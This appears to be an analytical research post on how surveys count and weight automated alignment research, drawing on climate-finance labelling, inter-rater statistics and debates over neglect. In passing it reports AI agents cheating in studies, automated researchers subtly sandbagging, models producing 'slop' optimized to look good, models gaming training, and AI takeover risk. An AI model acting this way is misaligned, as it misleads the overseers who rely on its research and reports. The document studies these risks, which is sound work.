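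The European Commission adapted the markers to measure climate spending in the EU's budget, using weights of 0%, 40% and 100%. The EU had promised to spend at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, and in 2021 the Commission reported that the EU had spent €216 billion, or 20.1%.

That figure depended on a change in the weights for one fund, the Connecting Europe Facility, which pays for transport, energy and telecommunications links. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022), the Commission retroactively applied the weights meant for the next budget period, which raised the fund's climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without the extra €10 billion, the total would have been about €206 billion, or 19.2% of the budget, and the EU would have missed its target.

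The European Court of Auditors thought many other weights were too generous as well. The Commission counted rail projects in this fund at 100% but similar ones in other funds at 40%. Overall, the auditors estimated that the Commission had overstated climate spending by at least €72 billion, which would put the real share at around 13%.

An alignment survey could run into the same problem. Suppose automated alignment research is the main purpose of ten papers and one of several purposes of another 100. Weights of 30%, 50% and 100% for the 100 papers would give totals of 40, 60 and 110. The surveyor could publish a range, as Oxfam does for climate aid. *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026) generally counts significant projects at 30% in its low estimate and up to 50% in its high one. But it would be simpler to report the ten and the 100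 separately, without weights.

### Would a second reader agree?

Extra columns are useful only if different people fill them in the same way. The Rio markers come with written definitions and a handbook of worked examples, but people still disagree about how to apply them. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* describes a review of Danish climate aid from 2016 to 2018 in which the reviewers would have chosen a different marker for more than half of the project commitments, even though Denmark had followed the OECD's guidance. In another case, three countries gave general funding to the same conservation organisation. Sweden marked adaptation to climate change as a principal objective, Denmark marked it as significant, and Japan didn't count it as an objective.

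The purpose column will probably be the least reliable of the three, even if surveyors record only stated purposes. The performer column should be more reliable, because whether an AI system chose any of the experiments is a fact about what happened.

Written definitions should also cover papers that don't give enough information. ETO tells its labellers to exclude an article from AI safety research if its argument or its relevance to AI is unclear. For automated research, a separate "unclear" category would be better, because papers often include little detail about what their AI systems did, and excluding all of these would make the total too low.

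To measure reliability, two people can label the same papers without seeing each other's answers. The simplest measure is the share of papers on which they agree, but that share can be high by chance if the category is rare. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

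Suppose two people label 100 papers, and each decides that AI chose the experiments in five of them. They have only one of those papers in common. They disagree about eight papers, so their observed agreement is 92%. If each had picked five papers at random, they would have agreed on 90.5% of the papers on average (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95). Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. If they had four papers in common, observed agreement would rise only to 98%, but kappa would rise to 0.79.

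A survey that reported only the 92% would look reliable even though its two labellers had picked almost entirely different papers. But kappa is unstable with so few papers. If three papers were on both lists instead of four, it would drop from 0.79 to 0.58, so surveyors should publish the raw numbers too. Kappa also can't detect a mistake that both labellers make, for example because they relied on the same misleading abstract.

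### Labels from a language model

A language model can label thousands of abstracts quickly, but it can use only the information in them. NIH, which assigns projects to categories by computer, acknowledges that the results depend on how clear and specific the text is.

Research on climate aid shows how hard it can be to interpret the results. Toetzke and colleagues labelled 1,500 aid projects by hand, trained a language model on them and applied it to the rest. The model found a climate link in only about 68% of the projects for which donors had marked climate as the principal objective. Donors had probably mislabelled some of the others. But Development Initiatives points out that many project descriptions are too short, and that sometimes only the full documents make the link to climate clear, so it is hard to tell how many errors were the donors' and how many were the model's.

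Alignment abstracts have similar gaps, since details of what an AI system did are often in the methods section.

Small error rates also matter more when a category is rare. Suppose 20 papers out of 1,000 are automated research. A model finds 18 of them but also flags 3% of the other 980, which is about 29 papers. The survey would report 47 papers, more than twice the true number, and most of them would be misclassified. Reading the 47 papers in full could correct this, but it wouldn't recover the two that the model missed.

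Models may be more useful for separating real growth from changes in labelling. Development Initiatives trained one on the projects that the UK's foreign ministry labelled as climate finance in 2022, then applied it to earlier years. The ministry had labelled 85% of the projects the model picked out in 2022, but only 56% of those it picked out in 2011, which suggests the ministry later broadened its definition. After adjusting for this, Development Initiatives estimated that the ministry's climate finance had grown by 7% since 2016, compared with 34% in the official figures. The 7% is uncertain because a model trained on recent descriptions may misclassify older projects. Still, an alignment surveyor could use the same method to apply this year's categories to earlier papers.

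### Is the extra detail worth the cost?

A single label is quick to assign, and the totals add up and are easy to explain. Each extra column takes more reading and adds more chance of error. Climate officials make a similar complaint about estimating a separate share for every project instead of using fixed weights, and one told Development Initiatives that just thinking about the extra work made them feel "tired".

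Filling in three columns for each paper instead of giving it one label could add several weeks of work. Suppose a survey has 800 papers, and a surveyor needs five minutes to label an abstract or 20 minutes to fill in three columns from the full paper. One label per paper would take about 67 hours, and three columns would take 267. If a second person also filled in the columns for every paper, the total would be 533 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. If the second person did only a random sample of 100 papers, the total would be 300 hours.

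Surveyors can get most of the benefit with less work by giving each paper one label for the problem studied and a yes-or-no mark for whether AI chose any of the experiments. For the five invented papers, this would give three on oversight, one on interpretability and one on red-teaming, with a yes for A, C and E. The subject totals add up to five, and the number of yes marks is the middle count. The survey would not record the purpose of paper D or the interpretability work in paper E. Recording purpose probably takes the most work, so it is worth adding only if readers need the broad count.

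Separate fields are the best of the four rules when surveyors have the resources to use them. When they don't, the best substitute is one label with a mark for automation. Full credit suits readers who want to find everything on a topic, provided surveyors also give the number of distinct papers.

Split credit is the hardest rule to defend for papers, because the shares have no basis in the work and papers rarely come with a budget showing what each part cost. It makes more sense for money when such a budget exists. For example, the UK counted two of the five components of an urban poverty project in Bangladesh fully as climate finance and excluded the other three. The two components made up 48% of the project's funding in 2022.

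The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety says it may adopt a richer structure than its current tree of agendas, which would be a good opportunity to add a label for automation.

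## Does a small count show that the work is neglected?

A funder can't infer from a small total alone that one more researcher in automated alignment research would achieve a lot. That also depends on how value grows with effort and on whether the surveyor counted the work that matters for the funder's decision.

### From a count to the value of one more researcher

The usual argument assumes that the value of work on a problem grows with the logarithm of effort:

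value = k × ln(effort)

The constant k covers how important the problem is and how readily it yields to work. With a logarithm, every doubling of effort adds the same amount of value, so going from 5 researchers to 10 achieves as much as going from 500 to 1,000. The value of one more unit is the slope of the curve:

value of one more unit = k ÷ effort

If two problems have the same k, but one has 10 researchers and the other has 500, a new researcher adds 50 times as much value to the first.

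The recounts of Arb Research's 2025 review ranged from 7 to 102 outputs. If outputs stand in for effort and k stays fixed, one more unit of effort is worth k ÷ 7 on the smallest count and k ÷ 102 on the largest. This almost fifteenfold difference comes entirely from the choice of labels.

The size of the gap also depends on the curve. If value grew with the square root of effort, the same two counts would give less than a fourfold difference. The logarithm can't be right for very small fields. The narrow count for the 2025 review was zero, and k ÷ 0 is undefined. The first researcher in an empty field may achieve little, with no tools, no shared tests and nobody to check the results, so the tenth could well be worth more than the first.

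### A narrow count needs a narrow importance

A worse mistake is to take k from one category and effort from another. For example, someone might argue that automating alignment research safely could decide how well the arrival of very powerful AI goes, and then point out that hardly anyone has run a study with AI agents from start to finish. The claim about importance applies to a broad category, which includes all the work that would make automated researchers trustworthy, while the count covers only studies run with AI agents from start to finish.

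Suppose the broad category has 100 researchers and a k of 100, so one more researcher is worth 1 point. Seven of the researchers work on studies that agents run almost alone. These studies account for 7% of the category's importance, so their k is 7.

| Importance (k) | Effort | Value of one more researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: 100 | Broad: 100 | 1 |
| Narrow: 7 | Narrow: 7 | 1 |
| Broad: 100 | Narrow: 7 | 14 |
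| Narrow: 7 | Broad: 100 | 0.07 |

The top two rows agree because their categories match. In the other two, the categories don't match, so the same researcher doing the same work appears to be worth either 14 times the correct value or one-fourteenth of it.

Narrow work is more neglected than the rest only if its share of the importance exceeds its share of the effort. If agent-run studies accounted for 20% of the importance instead of 7%, one more researcher would be worth about 3 points, and a funder would have a good reason to prefer those studies. But the 20% would have to come from an argument about what they can achieve, not from a survey of papers or people.

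Relabelling work doesn't change its marginal return. If a surveyor moves debate research from one heading to another, the people who study debate still do the same work, and a new colleague would add as much as before. When relabelling seems to make a grant more valuable, somebody has probably changed the effort in the formula without changing k.

### How far existing work can replace new work

A funder mainly needs to know how much existing work already does the job that the new work would do. They can estimate this by giving each kind of existing work a substitution weight, which is 1 if an existing researcher does the same job as a new one would and 0 if the existing work is no help. Effective effort, which replaces plain effort in the formula, is the number of researchers in each kind of work multiplied by its weight, summed over all kinds.

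The table applies this to two possible projects. One would check whether AI agents' alignment findings are correct, and the other would build better agents for alignment research. All the numbers are invented.

| Existing work | Researchers | Weight for checking findings | Weight for building agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment studies run by agents | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Scalable oversight | 40 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
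| Weak-to-strong generalization | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| AI-run interpretability | 30 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Automated red-teaming | 100 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| General research agents at AI companies | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| **Effective effort** | | **45** | **244** |

If the two projects are equally important, adding one person to checking is worth over five times as much as adding one to building. A single total for automated alignment research couldn't show this, because both projects would appear under the same heading with the same count.

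Most of the effective effort on building comes from the last row, which alignment surveys leave out. Without that row, the totals would be 35 and 44, and the two projects would look about equally neglected.

The weights are guesses, but changing them affects the estimate of effective effort less than changing the definition of "automated alignment research" affects the headcount. If the weight of scalable oversight for checking were 0.2 or 0.8 instead of 0.5, effective effort would be 33 or 57 instead of 45, which is less than a twofold range. The headcount has a nineteenfold range, from 10 researchers if only agent-run studies count to 190 if all five alignment rows do. Each weight is also assigned to a type of work regardless of its category, so effective effort stays at 45 whether or not oversight counts as "automated alignment research".

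One project can need different weights for different purposes. Anthropic's April study with nine Claude agents produced new weak-to-strong methods and lessons about how agents do research. Human work on weak-to-strong generalization is a close substitute for the methods but almost none for the lessons. A funder who wants better methods should therefore treat such a study as an addition to an existing field, even if agents have run few studies.

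Some existing work makes new work more valuable instead of replacing it. If better oversight lets people trust more of what agents find, each further agent-run study is more valuable, and k goes up. A large oversight field could then be a reason to fund automated research, but a surveyor who counted both in one category would miss this and see only that the category was crowded.

### When the existing methods could all fail together

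Whether one method can substitute for another also depends on whether both would fail for the same reason. Paul Christiano discusses this in *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announces his return as executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that tries to explain why neural networks behave as they do. He estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

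In Christiano's view, most current research tries to shape how models generalize from their training, prevent malicious behaviour, or detect misalignment. Many of these methods work by changing the training, and they would all fail at once if very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however people arrange it. Detection would still reveal the problem, but developers might have no good response to it.

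A backup that works differently therefore has few substitutes, even in a busy field, but it is needed less often. Suppose 300 people work on the main methods and 10 on a backup that matters only if the main methods break down, which has a 25% chance. On headcount alone, one more person is worth 30 times as much on the backup. But work on the main methods is three times as likely to matter (75% against 25%), which cuts the advantage to 10 times. If the people on the backup are also only a tenth as likely to succeed, the advantage disappears.

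Christiano argues for ARC by estimating its effect directly rather than by counting how many people do similar work. He gives the group about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, and estimates that its next few years of work would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. A direct estimate avoids the labelling problem, though this one comes from the person who runs the project. In a reply to a reader, Christiano also accepts one of the main arguments against projects like ARC, that existing methods may well be able to scale and developers may fail because they apply them badly. In that case, more effort on the main methods would be valuable even though many people already work on them.

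Automated alignment research on problems with a clear score is mostly work on the main alignment methods. The agents in Anthropic's August study, for example, searched for better ways to train known failures out of a model. If that kind of training stops working on more capable models, the agents' results will fail along with those of human researchers. So human research is a close substitute for this part of automated alignment research, even when the narrow count is near zero.

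### The dispute over "almost nobody"

The argument over neglect had a public airing in 2026, after a short forum post called *PSA* announced that "Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment". Its two authors both work on AI safety and say that neither of them works on alignment. They wrote it after talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community was trying directly to work out how to align superintelligent AI. (An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, had made a similar complaint, that far fewer people work on the problem than outsiders think.)

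To count, a person had to be working on making sure that superintelligent AI systems share human values or follow human instructions. The authors of *PSA* could name only a few groups:

- ARC
- probably Sequent, an organisation announced the day before
- parts of Google DeepMind, for its work on the theory of agents and some of its work on debate
- scattered people at universities or working independently

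They ended the list with two question marks. They classed capability evaluations, risk assessment, control, policy and demonstrations as indirect work, and thought research on understanding misalignment might deserve partial credit.

Christiano replied that a few hundred people probably do what he would call direct alignment work. His examples of techniques that should stay useful as AI improves include scalable supervision, the science of generalization, interpretability and red-teaming. He thought it would stretch the definition to exclude research because it improves existing methods step by step and might not scale indefinitely. Christiano's group was at the top of the post's list, so he wasn't defending his own share of the total. He does think machine-learning researchers and policymakers underrate foundational work.

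Another commenter objected that the post counted ARC, which is pursuing an ambitious and speculative version of interpretability, but not the people who build on current interpretability methods. The commenter suspected that the post excluded anyone who had any contact with today's leading models. A different reader couldn't see why Google DeepMind's work on debate counted when similar practical work didn't, because debate isn't indefinitely scalable either and only generates a training signal.

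Someone else suggested that the list is narrow because methods that work on current systems may reveal little about superintelligent ones, and people who aim at current systems tend to choose approaches that rely on the model being weak. The commenter wasn't sure how far to believe this.

The two sides disagree about how well incremental work can substitute for work aimed directly at superintelligence, but they seem to mostly agree about who does what. If the post's list covers 20 people and another 280 do incremental work, that would fit Christiano's "few hundred".

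| Weight for incremental work | Effective effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 160 |
| 1 | 300 |

A weight of 0.1 is rather pessimistic about incremental work, but it still more than doubles the effective effort on the list. So the "almost nobody" claim holds only if incremental work is worth almost nothing for superintelligence.

How much weight incremental work should get also depends on which systems the alignment methods are meant for. One reader distinguished methods meant to work at any level of ability from methods meant to work on the earliest superintelligent systems, which might then help to align their successors. Incremental work is probably a better substitute for the second kind.

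Automated alignment research is indirect work under the post's distinction. The post says that many people work on aligning the next generation of models so that those models can help align later ones, which is the usual plan for automating alignment research. Its phrase "almost nobody" is therefore not evidence that automated alignment research is neglected.

A note added later calls the post's original title unnecessarily provocative. The post also takes no strong view on exactly where to draw the line, which is reasonable for a quick post but makes the list a poor basis for a funding decision.

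### Small because unpromising

A field can also be small because people have considered it and decided against it. In the discussion of *PSA*, one commenter said theoretical alignment was in a slump because it is hard to see how it fits the largely trial-and-error way companies now build AI. Christiano disagreed about ARC, whose methods are meant for current language models. He added that incremental work naturally looks more attractive as AI improves, since the problems it addresses get closer to the long-run ones.

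OpenAI's 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher met similar doubts. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* reports little hope among the people consulted who understood both the problem and the plan, though it acknowledges that the sample was biased. One person in AI liked the idea at first, but had assumed that OpenAI meant something else.

A small count can't show whether automated alignment research was neglected. The field was about the right size if the doubters were right that the work had low returns, but too small if the work in fact offered high returns for the effort. Their doubts are now weaker in one respect, since agents have beaten human baselines on alignment problems with a clear score. Whether agents can do the conceptual part of the research is still open.

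### Work that companies don't publish

Surveys rely on published work, so they can miss much of what companies do. One example may be Google DeepMind's automated alignment research team, which Arb Research lists in its 2025 review. An outline of the company's safety teams by g-leech (2025) puts the team in a group called "AGI Safety & Alignment", alongside teams for interpretability and amplified oversight (Google DeepMind's name for scalable oversight). The outline uses the same wording as the review, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. Neither source gives the team's size.

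Arb Research also lists 14 outputs for Google DeepMind, which has a team for automated alignment research. None of the titles mentions automating research, so a surveyor who counted papers by title would have found no such work at the company. But the list is only a selection, and the team may build tools that other teams use in their papers.

Unseen work of this kind distorts small counts the most. Suppose the team has ten people and does exactly the job a funder has in mind. Adding them to a count of 10 halves the estimated value of one more researcher, while adding them to an effective effort of 45 lowers it by 18%.

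Delaney and colleagues found a similar gap in their 2024 study of three AI companies. They counted no papers on multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when AI systems interact. But DeepMind had a team on game theory and multi-agent systems, and had published a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents. This work fell outside the dataset for reasons such as a first author from another institution or a title that lacked the search terms.

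Companies have several reasons not to publish safety research. A method that makes a system safer may also make it more capable, so publishing it would help competitors. Details of a defence can also help attackers, which is why Delaney and colleagues suspect that robustness is less neglected than its paper count suggests. And some researchers don't want to do the work of writing a paper. The competitive reason applies strongly to automated research, because a system that runs alignment experiments well can probably run other AI experiments too.

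### What companies would pay for anyway

Even a perfect count covers only past effort, and a funder also needs to know what others will do next. If a grant pays for five years of a researcher's time and companies would have done four years of that work anyway, the grant adds only one year of work.

Delaney and colleagues tried to predict this by asking three questions about each of their research categories: whether the work would improve a company's reputation, whether it would help the company comply with regulation, and whether it would make the company's products more useful.

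Their answers led them to treat categories with equal counts differently. Unlearning, which removes dangerous or private knowledge from a model, had two papers, and so did safety by design, which looks for fundamentally safer ways to build AI. They named only safety by design as likely to progress slowly without outside support. Unlearning can help a company comply with European privacy law and avoid embarrassing leaks of personal data, while safety by design is a long-term bet that probably won't improve products soon. Multi-agent safety and the control of untrusted AI systems both had no papers, but they named only multi-agent safety. The third area they named was research on "model organisms", AI systems deliberately built to misbehave so that researchers can study them.

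The study had no category for automated alignment research, but the same three questions apply to each part of that research. The table's answers for red-teaming, interpretability and debate follow Delaney and colleagues' reasoning about the nearest categories, and the answers in the other two rows extend that reasoning.

| Part of the work | Why a company would pay | What it may leave undone |
|---|---|---|
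| Agents that run experiments | The same agents speed up the development of better products | Little |
| Automated red-teaming | Regulators ask for safety tests, and failures embarrass the company | Tests that the company's own models might fail |
| AI-run interpretability | It attracts technical staff and may show how to improve models | Work with no foreseeable use in a product |
| Debate and similar oversight methods | Little reason while the methods are years from use | Most of it |
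| Checks on agents' safety findings | Some reason, because false results waste money | Checks that could delay a release |

The last row is the hardest to judge. A company that relies on agents has a commercial reason to find out when their research is wrong, but that reason is weaker for safety research. A false result about how to make a model more capable usually comes to light when the model doesn't improve, while a false result about safety may go unnoticed until the model does harm. Delaney and colleagues also point out that research on misbehaving models can raise alarm, invite regulation and make a company easier to sue by showing that it knew of a danger. Evidence that an automated safety programme is unreliable could have the same effects.

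Company work may also be a poor substitute for outside work when the company is testing itself. Delaney and colleagues think governments and philanthropists should support safety evaluations however much companies spend on them, because companies have an incentive to make the tests too easy. Under the weighting above, a company's own tests should get a weight below 1.

Their analysis does not cover whether a line of research is promising, whether it might do harm or which institutions are best placed to pursue it, and they warn against using the analysis alone to choose grants. It also leaves out the values of a company's staff and leaders. Those values could matter a good deal here, because OpenAI set up Superalignment when automated alignment research had no prospect of a quick return.

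### People, money and computing in 2025 and 2026

Companies seem to supply much of this work. Arb Research lists "most of the industry" as the funder of the category "Black-box make-AI-solve-it", which contains two of the 12 clear cases in the broad count for 2025.

The effort looks smaller when measured by staff. In Arb Research's table, safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at the best-staffed of five large AI companies and less than 1% at the worst, and a team for automated alignment research can only be a fraction of that. But headcount becomes a less reliable measure of effort as AI does more of the work. In Anthropic's sample week in July 2026, safety took 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out. The two percentages have different bases, since a company's staff includes people who don't work on research, and safety covers more than alignment. Even so, a funder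 who saw only the headcount would probably underestimate the effort.

Spending is an even weaker guide for the same reason. Anthropic's April project cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, so a low total could still represent a lot of research.

Automation is also spreading within agendas that surveys count under other categories. ARC works on theory, and in August 2026 it was hiring an "automation lead". According to *Returning to ARC*, ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and the new engineer would build better tools, get access to models and computing, and automate the group's technical work as quickly as possible. A surveyor would probably count this person under theory or interpretability. If other groups do the same, effort on automating alignment research could grow quickly without raising the count in that category.

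### Is it neglected?

Automated alignment research is hard to call neglected when it consists of building AI systems that can run experiments, because companies have strong commercial reasons to build them and philanthropists can add little. The argument for neglect is much stronger for work on whether people can trust the results. Of the 12 clear cases in the broad count for 2025, only *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* has a title about automated researchers doing bad work. Companies have weak commercial reasons to look for such failures when they concern safety, and their own checks can't fully replace independent ones.

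If current methods break down, Christiano expects attempts to buy time to yield months or years, not decades. During that time, AI systems may still produce conceptual research that is "slop", optimized to look good in the short term, while the few people able to judge it are busy with immediate threats. Methods for checking such research would be far more useful if people developed them before that period rather than during it.

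The count may make the work look more neglected than it is, partly because the 2025 review closed in November of that year. It misses work published in 2026, including Bowkis and colleagues' analysis of how automated alignment could go wrong, a review of how people can keep up with AI research, and two Anthropic studies that recorded how their agents cheated. Scalable oversight and control may also transfer to checking well enough to deserve a weight above 0.5. Outside teams sometimes can't use the largest models, and the most informative records of agents at work are inside the companies. An outside team could therefore have a low k and achieve little, even if almost no one else worked in its field.

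On this evidence, building research agents is not neglected, but independent checking of their safety findings probably is. The second judgment is much less certain and could change if companies published how many people check their agents' alignment research and how often those people overturn a result.
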